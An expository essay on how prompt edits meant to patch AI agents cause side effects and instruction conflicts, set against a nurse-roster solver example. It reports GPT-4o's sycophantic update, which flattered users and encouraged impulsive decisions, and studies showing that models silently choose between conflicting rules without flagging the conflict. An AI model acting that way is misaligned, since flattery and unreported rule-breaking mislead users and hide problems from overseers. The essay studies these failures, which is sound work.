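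After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger and gave a clue to the source. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, became examples for further training and made the model even more likely to mention them.

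OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes dealt with the cause for future models, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and many of that model's training examples contained goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

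OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI added a line to Codex's standing instructions, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The line makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. Contrary to the advice in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, it names six specific creatures, although it also names the general category. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the line helped.

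The instruction did not remove the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026), people who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a different agent program, found it calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. OpenClaw presumably sent its own instructions, without the ban. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention the creatures again.

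A ban can also remove a word but leave traces of the idea. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models named a concept in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt mentioned it, and in none when the prompt told them to avoid it. But the outputs under the ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it. This would be harmless for goblins, but it could matter if the ward told its agent to ignore nurses' ages, because a search of the replies for mentions of age would find nothing even if age still had some influence.

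### A stopgap for flattery

A year before the goblins, OpenAI used a prompt edit as a temporary measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

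By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, a change that reached users faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours but removed the cause.

OpenAI confirmed that its edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was a temporary workaround and that the phrase "try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt was not responsible for the model's sycophancy. The new prompt included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old prompt had briefly looked like the cause, and an OpenAI employee had written publicly that it had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote. Willison (2025) published the two wordings side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, then added a correction reporting OpenAI's confirmation.

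Telling an agent not to flatter users can reduce flattery whatever caused it, so a successful prompt edit is weak evidence about the cause of a failure. A team that stops investigating once the complaints stop may leave the cause in place.

### Which kind of failure the ward had

The agent approved Ben's swap when its prompt contained no rule about rest. If the missing rule was the only cause, the new sentence removes it. But if training had made the agent too likely to agree with whoever was asking, the sentence would offset that tendency for only one pair of shifts, and the agent would keep approving other swaps that it should refuse. The ward could check which explanation is right by submitting requests that break its older rules, such as a swap to which only one nurse has agreed, and seeing whether the agent approves them.

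A solver model also has something like a habit. Roster A still costs 100, less than the 106 of roster D, so the solver would return to it if somebody deleted the rest rule. But while the rule is in place, the solver can't choose a forbidden roster, however much money it would save. An agent follows an instruction only if the instruction affects the probabilities more than the habit does. In 39.9% of failures, the instruction lowered a forbidden word's probability, but not by enough.

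OpenAI could retrain its model or restore an older one. The ward can't, but it can edit the prompt, change the tools or choose another model. If its supplier later trains the habit out of the model, the added instruction will stay in the prompt until somebody deletes it.

Developers still routinely add prompt lines to counter a model's trained habits. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, recommends a line listing stock phrases to avoid, including "delve". According to the guide, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's earlier models but is also more sensitive to other information in its context, and an unclear line in a skill file may cause it to stop work early. With such a model, the ward's sentence would probably prevent more bad swaps, but careless wording could also block more good ones.

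## Side effects of prompt edits on behaviour they were not meant to touch

In the ward example, whose figures are invented, adding a sentence about night shifts to the prompt also made the agent refuse or query about 20 more harmless swaps a year. Companies and researchers have reported similar side effects in real systems. One of the best documented went unnoticed during several weeks of testing.

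### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company dealt with this through training, product changes and a new system prompt instruction. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail".

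Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had been reporting worse results since early March, but two unrelated product changes had also reduced quality, which obscured the cause. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

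The instruction was about length but harmed coding, and the two are probably connected. Anthropic says the new model's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. What an agent writes between tool calls becomes part of its input at the next step, so a 25-word limit on this text may have removed notes the model would have used. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to final responses.

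Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Ablating one line therefore measures its effect only alongside the lines that remain, just as the effect of the ward's rest rule depended on whether the weekend rule was in force.

The published evidence is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. It also doesn't report how many other evaluations showed no drop. If the engineers ran dozens, one might well have fallen by 3% by chance, although a drop on two models makes that less likely. Detecting such a small drop takes many test runs, which may be one reason the first round of testing missed it.

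Anthropic wrote the instruction while preparing for Opus 4.7, to correct a habit of that model, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so users of Opus 4.6 got the side effect of a fix meant for another model. Under the new release rules, Anthropic restricts changes meant for one model to that model. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. If a change might make the agent less capable, the company will add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

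### A chef in a job-scoring agent

Anthropic's length limit applied to everything the agent wrote. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested whether a narrower edit affects only the behaviour it addresses. They used career-ops, an open-source agent that scores job advertisements for a candidate. The software joins the agent's instructions from many text files into one prompt. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent gives each job a score from 1 to 5 for how well the candidate's background fits.

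Lin and Liu compared the original prompt with three edited versions. They used each of the four prompts to score 12 job advertisements three times, for a total of 144 trials.

| Edit | Average change in the fit score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 200-line module on evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| A "Professional Chef" entry in the table of job types, with a note on culinary jobs | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
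| Different heading levels, emoji and section order, with the same meaning | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

The chef entry raised the average score from 2.72 to 2.89, even though none of the 12 advertisements was related to cooking. It didn't change any of the agent's recommendations. Lin and Liu point out that a shift like this could still matter if another system used the scores to rank jobs, and that a test of recommendations alone would miss it.

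Lin and Liu describe the chef entry as irrelevant to the fit score. Its subject is irrelevant, but the entry is part of a table on which the score depends. The agent uses this table to recognise what type of job an advertisement describes, and Lin and Liu chose the fit score as their main outcome because it was the agent's score "most directly downstream" of the table. The recipe module was much longer but had no such connection to the score, and it had no detectable effect.

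In an ordinary program, an extra table entry that matched no advertisement would leave every score unchanged. If the shift is real, the agent doesn't use its table that way, and a team that adds a job type should recheck the scores for all the others. But the experiment is weak evidence that an edit disturbs unrelated parts of a prompt.

The shift may also be chance. The reported effect size is 0.63, so the average change was 0.63 times the standard deviation of the changes across the 12 advertisements. A paired t-test then gives t = 0.63 × √12 ≈ 2.18, just short of the 2.20 needed for significance at the 5% level, even without correcting for the three edits tested. The score rose for eight of the 12 advertisements, and if rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more would rise about one time in five. The interval in the table excludes zero because Lin and Liu calculated it by resampling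 the 12 results, which tends to make intervals too narrow when there are so few results.

### Attention has no boundaries between modules

Lin and Liu base their concern on the way language models read a prompt. Nearly all current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token i, the model calculates a weight for that token and every earlier token j, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In the standard form, the weight is

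exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where q and k are lists of d numbers that the model computes for each token, and the sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. The exponential function is always positive, so every earlier token gets some weight.

The ward's agent has the whole system prompt in its context when it writes the token that approves or refuses a swap. The model may have learned to infer from a heading such as "Night shifts" where the sentences below it apply, but the heading is only more text and doesn't confine them to requests about night shifts. In a conventional program, by contrast, a function can't read another function's private variables, even if it is badly written.

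Instructions in a prompt need to affect behaviour beyond the paragraph they appear in. An instruction to answer in the nurse's own language, for example, would be useless if it affected only its own paragraph. But this also means that nobody can rule out a side effect by checking where in the prompt an edit is.

A prompt edit doesn't necessarily cause side effects just because the model can attend to it. An attention weight can be positive but too small to change any answer, and a model can learn in training to ignore text irrelevant to the request. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the missing boundary "does not by itself prove leakage" in any particular system. The model could attend to their 200-line recipe module throughout, but the module's measured effect was close to zero.

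### General rules that helped one task and hurt another

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports larger side effects. Commey ran two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three sets of 30 tests. In the first set, the model had to extract data as JSON, a format that other programs can read, and a reply failed if it contained anything else. In the second, the model answered questions about a supplied text, and an answer passed only if it contained a citation marker and the expected words. The third set tested whether the model followed instructions about format, such as the number of bullet points.

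Commey then added a set of general rules to each request. The table gives the number of tests passed.

| Tests | Qwen 2.5, before | Qwen 2.5, with rules | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction (30) | 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Cited answers (30) | 26 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Format instructions (30) | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| All tests (90) | 50 | 48 | 39 | 44 |

On Qwen, the same rules fixed most of the extraction failures but broke most of the cited answers. The overall pass rate barely changed, so a team tracking only that rate would have missed the damage. A team testing only on Llama would have missed it too, because cited answers improved slightly there.

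One explanation is that some of the general rules contradicted the tasks. To test this, Commey wrote another version of the guidance that told the model to preserve each task's format and use only the supplied sources. Extraction improved on both models, to 25 and 29 out of 30. Cited answers still fell, from 26 to 21 on Qwen and from 19 to 16 on Llama. Drops of five and three tests could be chance, but the new wording evidently didn't protect the tasks reliably.

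The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained by chance results on a few tests, but it is less clear how far it applies elsewhere. Both models are small and old for 2026, and Commey ran compressed versions of them. The same person wrote the tasks, the rules and the checks, and generated some of the 30 tests in each set from templates, so similar tests may have failed together. Commey ran each test only once per prompt. The citation check looks for markers and expected words, so a failed answer may still have been correct. On Qwen, 51% of the individual checks on cited answers still passed with the rules, down from 91%, which suggests that many failed answers met part of what the check required.

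### Corrections that made an agent worse

A team can also patch an agent by adding examples of its mistakes with the right answers. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found that this made two of three agents worse.

Yoon and Kim's agents handled requests to an online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each agent was a chain of four modules, each a separate call to a language model. A rewriter restated the customer's request, a planner identified the intent, a router chose which tool to use, and a response generator wrote the reply. Yoon and Kim first looked for the weakest module by replacing one module's output at a time with a stronger model's answer and measuring how much the result improved. Replacing the router's output helped most for all three agents.

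The researchers patched the router by adding five examples to its prompt, each with an input, a wrong output and the correct output. They left the instructions unchanged. For comparison, they patched the rewriter in the same way. A separate language model rated how badly each module had done, and the researchers combined its ratings into a failure score, where lower is better.

| Agent's model | Test tasks | Failure score before | Change after patching the router | Change after patching the rewriter |
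|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 111 | 3.69 | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32b | 49 | 3.53 | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | 3.60 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The share of tasks in which the agent chose the right tool, a simpler measure, also fell. With GPT-4o-mini it dropped from 37.8% (42 tasks) to 33.3% (37 tasks), and with Qwen3-32b from 44.9% (22 tasks) to 24.5% (12 tasks). None of the gains from patching the rewriter was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, although they look encouraging.

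Yoon and Kim attribute the damage to what they call a linguistic contract, in which each module adapts to the typical output of the one before it, including the typical errors. Correcting an error may then disrupt a module that had been compensating for it. They estimated this adaptation by giving the router cleaner input and checking whether the final result improved. The result improved in 98% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 96% with Qwen3-32b, the two agents that the patch harmed, and in none with Llama 4 Scout.

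Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and two of the study's results count against the explanation that the response generator had come to depend on the router's errors. If it had, replacing the router's output with the stronger model's answer should also have done harm, but this gave the largest improvement in the study, lowering GPT-4o-mini's failure score by 2.01. The right tool also became rarer in the router's own output, before the response generator had received anything. A simpler possibility is that the five examples, all severe errors in choosing a tool, pushed the router towards the tools they named when those tools were wrong.

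Attention across a shared prompt could explain how five examples in the router's prompt changed the router's other choices. It can't explain how one module affects another here, because each module is a separate call with its own prompt.

The size of the damage to Qwen3-32b is also uncertain, because its examples came from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes rather than its own. Yoon and Kim tested patches in only one kind of shop agent, and only on the agent's first action. Only the examples did harm. When they had GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions instead, the failure score hardly changed (−0.01). This result is more relevant to the ward's patch, which is also an instruction.

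### How common side effects are, and how large

Any change to a prompt, even a meaningless one, can alter some answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions from four collections. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. Individual questions changed much more, in both directions. In one collection GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points on average, but the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 10 points. For GPT-5.4 that tenth lost 26 points. (Both figures already exclude an estimate of the change that repeated sampling alone would produce.)

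Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, and the affected questions differed from model to model. The models mostly answered without reasoning in these tests. When GPT-5.4 reasoned briefly before answering, its answers became much more stable, though not completely. So if one of the ward's old test cases fails after a sentence is added to the prompt, any new sentence might have caused the failure, whatever it said.

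Edits that respond to failures can do far more damage. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, one of its own failures and had it revise its instructions. The original instructions had three lines, one of which set the length and format of answers. On average, a revision corrected its answers to about 10 of the 37 questions it had been getting wrong (28%) and broke about 44 of the 143 it had been getting right (31%). Only four of the 27 revisions raised the score.

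More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before it answered, used the wrong format or left out the answer line. Revisions that kept the original line about length and format lost 4.9 points on average, and those that changed it lost 26. In a second experiment, Rong He put that line where the model couldn't edit it. Revisions then broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers, and revisions of sound instructions lowered accuracy by 1 point at most. Changing only the whitespace in the prompt moved accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 points, so most of this remaining loss could be noise. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and the model in the first usually rewrote all of its instructions, a much bigger edit than adding a sentence.

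Adding a patch to an agent's prompt can also break tasks the patch was not meant to affect. *Trace2Skill* (2026) revised an agent's instructions over ten rounds, each time choosing the patch that did best on its own. One round fixed 57 test tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. The tasks that had prompted the patches were not in the test set, so no patch had targeted the tasks it broke. Some of these results would presumably have changed on a rerun with the same instructions, but overall accuracy levelled off.

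Several studies found little or no effect:

- In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), researchers pasted the default system prompt in twice. Qwen3-4B's score on a test of tool use went from 22.9 to 23.6, well within the normal variation between runs. Adding relevant instructions of about the same length raised it to 37.5.
- The experiments in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant emotional stories to cases that models had to decide by rule. The decisions shifted by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.3 to +2.1.
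- *The Powerless Noise* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that irrelevant documents improve a model's answers. With newer models and a better prompt, the effect largely disappeared.

In the Skill study's dilution probes, models also followed the unchanged rules about as often after a revision as before. Older models seem to have been more sensitive to unrelated prompt changes. In *Principled Personas* (2025), irrelevant details in the model's assigned persona, such as a name or a colour, had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. But those figures are based on the worst of several personas, so they overstate the effect of a typical edit.

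No one has randomly sampled the patches that teams actually make, so the share with side effects is unknown. Irrelevant text usually changes a recent model's average result by only a point or two, though it can flip individual answers. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, the made-up words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average by 8.5 points on one collection and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 5.9 on another. The larger losses mostly followed edits that applied to every reply, such as Anthropic's length limit, Commey's general rules and the revisions that changed Qwen3-4B's answer format. Most of the very large losses were in small models.

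The ward's sentence doesn't affect the length or format of replies, which is reassuring. But it does affect approval, and every swap request ends in an approval decision, so the sentence resembles the chef entry more than the recipe module. Its side effects are most likely to appear in harmless swaps that involve a night shift. They may also be too small for studies like these to detect, since the rise of two percentage points invented for the ward is close to the variation that blank space alone produced in Qwen3-4B.

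## When old and new rules conflict

The ward's rest rule caused no trouble until August. By then the ward had also added a rule that a senior nurse must lead every shift. Six nurses were on leave, and Amal was the only senior nurse who could work Monday night or Tuesday early. For those two shifts, the model's rules came down to three constraints:

- Monday night needs a senior nurse: x[Amal,Mon,night] ≥ 1.
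- Tuesday early needs a senior nurse: x[Amal,Tue,early] ≥ 1.
- Nobody works an early shift straight after a night shift: x[Amal,Mon,night] + x[Amal,Tue,early] ≤ 1.

Together, the two staffing constraints require the sum of the variables to be at least 2, but the rest rule caps it at 1. No roster can satisfy all three constraints, so the solver returns none and reports that the model is infeasible.

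### Finding the rules that clash

The ward can't tell from the result "infeasible" which of the more than 3,000 constraints in its August model conflict. The solver company Gurobi recommends computing an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, or IIS (also called an irreducible infeasible subsystem). This is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them allows the rest to hold.

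The three constraints above form an IIS, because any two of them can hold together. Without the Monday rule, Amal works only on Tuesday. Without the Tuesday rule, she works only on Monday night. Without the rest rule she works both, as she did in March. (The solver's list would also include the limits that keep the other senior nurses off these shifts, since recalling one of them from leave would solve the problem too.)

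A simple way to find an IIS is to drop the constraints one at a time. If the remaining model is still infeasible, the dropped constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The constraints left at the end form an IIS. On the ward this would take more than 3,000 solves. Gurobi bases its method on a 1990 paper by Gleeson and Ryan, which derives the conflicting set from a proof that a linear model is infeasible. The sum above is a small proof of this kind, because it adds constraints together to reach a contradiction. For models with whole-number variables, Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* warns that finding an IIS can take a lot of computation.

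A model can contain several conflicts. Suppose the senior nurse due to lead Tuesday night falls ill, and only Amal could replace her. The rules requiring a senior nurse on Tuesday early and Tuesday night now can't both be met under the limit of one shift a day. Dropping the rest rule would resolve the Monday conflict but not this one, so the solver would still find no roster. Gurobi also notes that the IIS its software returns isn't necessarily the smallest one.

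### The cheapest rules to break

An IIS shows which rules clash, but the ward still has to decide which of them should give way. Elastic relaxation turns this decision into another optimisation problem. The ward lets the solver break each rule at a penalty, and the solver looks for the lowest total penalty that makes a roster possible. Suppose the ward sets these penalties:

| Rule | Penalty for breaking it |
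|---|---|
| Monday night needs a senior nurse | 50 |
| Tuesday early needs a senior nurse | 30 |
| Tuesday night needs a senior nurse | 50 |
| No early shift straight after a night shift | 20 |
| One shift a day | 25 |

Both conflicts involve Tuesday early, so leaving that shift without a senior nurse resolves both for a penalty of 30. Elastic relaxation produces this repair because repairing the conflicts separately would bring the total penalty to 45. The lowest-penalty repair for the Monday conflict alone is to break the rest rule, which adds 20 and gives Amal the same pair of shifts as in March. Fixing the Tuesday conflict would then add another 25, and Amal would work all three shifts.

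Gurobi describes its version as finding the smallest change that restores feasibility "with respect to some specified metric". The choice of metric can determine which repair the solver picks. If the ward had simply counted broken rules, all three repairs of the Monday conflict would have tied, and the solver could have picked any of them.

As long as the ward uses elastic relaxation only when no roster satisfies every rule, its old fixes hold in all other months.

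### How soft constraints bring back an old failure

The ward might make its rules permanently soft so that it always gets a roster. Suppose Rule 1 is the rest rule, Rule 2 is the limit on weekends, and the solver can choose from three rosters. Roster P breaks Rule 1, Q breaks Rule 2, and R breaks neither.

| Roster | Cost | With a penalty of 6 on Rule 1 | With a further penalty of 5 on Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
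| P | 100 | 106 | 106 |
| Q | 104 | 104 | 109 |
| R | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Solver returns | P | Q | P |

The solver first returns P, and somebody complains about the missing rest. The ward adds a penalty of 6 for breaking Rule 1, which makes Q the best-scoring roster. Then somebody complains about weekends, so the ward adds a penalty of 5 for breaking Rule 2. The solver returns P again, and the first failure is back, although nobody has changed Rule 1 or its penalty.

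The penalty needed to keep P out depends on the other penalties. If p₁ and p₂ are the penalties on Rules 1 and 2, the totals are 100 + p₁ for P, 104 + p₂ for Q and 112 for R. Before the second patch, any p₁ above 4 kept P out. With p₂ at 5, p₁ has to be above 9. R wins only if p₁ is above 12 and p₂ is above 8. The ward could set both penalties that high, but these thresholds depend on the rosters' costs, which change every month.

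Ranking the rules is more reliable. The solver first minimises breaches of Rule 1, then breaches of Rule 2 without adding breaches of Rule 1, and finally cost. In the example this gives R. A new rule at the bottom of the ranking can't cause more breaches of the existing rules, but one placed higher can cause more breaches of the rules below it.

### Contradictions in a prompt

In June, after an early shift went unstaffed, the ward added another sentence to its agent's prompt: "Always approve a request that fills an empty shift." In July a nurse calls in sick for Tuesday's early shift, and Ben, who is working Monday night, offers to take her place. The new sentence requires the agent to approve his request, but the sentence about rest forbids it. The software passes the prompt to the language model without checking whether the rules are compatible, so it raises no error and the agent still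 answers Ben.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". It advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove conflicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a tip sheet for a 2025 model, says that GPT-5 follows instructions much better than its predecessors but, as a side effect, can struggle with conflicting ones.

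Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, looked for such conflicts in the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (1,490 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines). For Claude Code, he divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand, for example as a mandate or a prohibition on a certain topic. He then identified 21 patterns in which blocks interfered with one another:

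| Pattern | Number |
|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 |
| The same rule in several places with slightly different wording | 13 |
| Unclear priority | 2 |
| Undeclared dependency between rules | 2 |

All four contradictions concern TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a list of tasks. One part of the prompt requires the agent to always use it, while the instructions for saving code changes and proposing them for review forbid it. A sensible reader might treat the prohibition as an exception to the general rule, but a solver can't, because requiring a variable to always be 1 and also to be 0 in one situation makes the model infeasible when that situation arises.

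Mason considers 20 of the 21 patterns detectable by static checks, which compare the blocks' topics and types without running a language model. But the checks need the topics and types to be labeled first, and only one person assigned those labels. The study also uses the 21 patterns it found as its standard of correctness, so there is no independent measure of how many conflicts the checks would miss or wrongly report.

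In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, an automatic check flagged 28 conflicts, but a researcher who reviewed them by hand confirmed only 16. One confirmed conflict was between an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and another, a few lines later, to create them in `packages/components`.

Mason also asked a series of language models to read the three prompts and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. In October 2026 he corrected three statements about this part of the study:

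- The original paper said that each search continued until three models in a row had voted to stop. That was true only for Claude Code. The other two searches ended at the first such vote.
- It named human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models had instructions not to repeat earlier ones, so they couldn't confirm them.
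- It claimed that different models discover different kinds of problems. This is now only a hypothesis, because the instruction not to repeat findings would make any series of models diverge.

The corrections don't affect the 21 patterns in Claude Code's prompt. But Mason analysed only the text of the prompts, not the agents' behaviour, and he acknowledges that a contradiction may never lead to a wrong action.

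### Which instruction the model follows

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on instructions that contradicted each other, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name. When two conflicting instructions were in the system message, only 11% to 36% of the replies that followed either one followed the second, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. The labels may explain part of this, since one instruction was labelled as the operator's policy and the other as a project's configuration. But when the researchers put a user's instruction and a saved note into one message, and tested both orders, the models still followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time.

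Other experiments disagree about the order:

| Study | Conflicting instructions | Which one tended to win |
|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues | Two lines in a system message | The earlier one |
| He and colleagues | Two requirements in a user's request | The later one |
| Lee and colleagues | Two personas in a system prompt | Neither, with the first favoured in 52.5% of answers that took a side |

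*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used mostly longer requests and older models, which may explain the difference. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models by giving them two opposite personas at once, such as a buyer and a seller. The content of the personas mattered more than their order. With the buyer and seller, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's.

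So the ward can't assume that a sentence added at the end of its prompt will override an older one. If the agent follows the older sentence, the patch appears not to work, and if it follows the new one, the patch undoes an earlier fix.

A contradiction may also have no measurable effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. In some sessions, a second file prohibited comments of this kind inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 63.7% of functions without the prohibition and 64.1% with it. The prohibition did not measurably weaken the original rule, so it would have failed if somebody had added it to stop these comments. McMillan tested only one simple rule, and the prompt gave a reason for it (an internal code audit), so the result may not extend to rules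 such as the ward's.

### Whether the model reports the conflict

Models often acknowledge a contradiction when asked about it but don't mention it while doing a task. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers to a direct question, but stated it in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. Another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% gave no sign of the conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for phrases that flagged or hedged a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. The search could have missed unusual wording, but probably not often enough to change this conclusion.

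The ward could instruct its agent to report conflicts. He et al. tried this with four models from 2024. With the instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests that contained a conflict, up from 1% without it, but also on 40% of requests that contained none. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 84% and 22%.

A narrower instruction worked better in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). Two coding agents were told to follow the existing code wherever the documentation conflicted with it, and to point out each inconsistency. In all 160 runs, the agents reported the conflicts they found. That figure doesn't count conflicts they missed, and a conflict between documentation and code is a different problem from a conflict between two rules.

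Ranking instructions by priority, as one would rank a solver's rules, helps some models a great deal. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models that the lowest number takes priority. Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 76% of the replies that chose one of the instructions, and in 95% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-27B reached 98.5% with reasoning, but only 87% if replies that followed none of the instructions count as failures. By that stricter count, no model reliably kept even two levels of priority in order 95% of the time. The researchers tested no closed models, so the best current agents may do better.

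### Hard rules and weighted rules

The agent may seem to lose old fixes because it runs on a language model. But the solver lost one too, when it returned roster P for the second time. Combining hard and soft rules in the same example shows what made the difference:

| Rule 1 (rest) | Rule 2 (weekends) | Roster returned | Rest failure returns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, penalty 6 | Soft, penalty 5 | P | Yes |
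| Soft, penalty 6 | Hard | P | Yes |
| Hard | Soft, penalty 5 | Q | No |
| Hard | Hard | R | No |

The old fix keeps working whenever the old rule is hard, whether the new rule is hard or weighted. Making only the new rule hard doesn't help, because it removes Q but leaves P at 106 against R at 112. Whether an old failure can return therefore depends on whether the old rule is hard or weighted, not on whether the system is a solver or a language model. Every instruction in a prompt counts as weighted, because it only changes the probabilities of the agent's replies.

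Weighted rules still work differently in a solver model than in an agent's prompt. In a soft solver model, the ward can read the penalties, calculate that the one on Rule 1 must rise above 9 to keep P out, and print a list of every rule the chosen roster breaks. A prompt has no such numbers, so the ward can only estimate the relative weight of two sentences by testing them, and the result may change with their wording or with the model.

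Hard rules have a drawback that weighted rules avoid. In August the ward has no roster until somebody decides which rule to relax, whereas the agent answers Ben's July request immediately, probably without mentioning that it had to break a rule.

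## Testing a changed solver model against past failures

A hard rest rule excludes Amal's March roster only while the rule is in the model and written correctly. An analyst can delete it by accident, type ≥ instead of ≤, or apply it to 28 pairs of neighbouring days instead of 29. Past failures are good tests for such mistakes because the ward can check a stored roster against a formula with simple arithmetic.

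### Stored rosters

The ward saves the March roster together with March's staffing numbers, leave and skills. After every change to the model, a short program puts the saved values into the constraints. For Amal's Monday night and Tuesday early shifts, the left side of the rest rule is 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. The roster is therefore infeasible, and the test passes. The program doesn't need a solver and gives the same answer every time, whereas a test of an agent has to be repeated and scored as a rate.

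The ward also stores good rosters, which must remain feasible. They guard against rules that are too strict, and the most useful ones come close to breaking the rule:

| Shifts in the stored roster | Left side of the rest rule for Monday and Tuesday | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday night, Tuesday early | 1 + 1 = 2 | Rule broken |
| Monday night, Wednesday early | 1 + 0 = 1 | Rule satisfied |
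| Monday off, Tuesday early | 0 + 1 = 1 | Rule satisfied |

If someone had banned working both a night shift and an early shift in the same week, the roster with the Wednesday shift would have become infeasible and its test would have failed.

A bad roster should also be infeasible because it breaks the rule it is meant to test. Suppose one nurse worked every weekend in the March roster. Once the ward adds its weekend rule, that roster breaks both the weekend rule and the rest rule, so it would stay infeasible even if somebody deleted the rest rule. The test therefore has to check which rules the roster breaks, or use a roster with only one fault.

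In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) build single-fault plans for vehicle routing, where a model assigns customers to vehicles. They alter a feasible plan to break one kind of rule. To test a capacity limit, for example, they move a customer from one vehicle to another, which changes the two loads from 14.5 and 16.1 to 18.0 and 12.6. They then set the vehicle capacity to 17.48, so the original plan still fits and the altered one doesn't.

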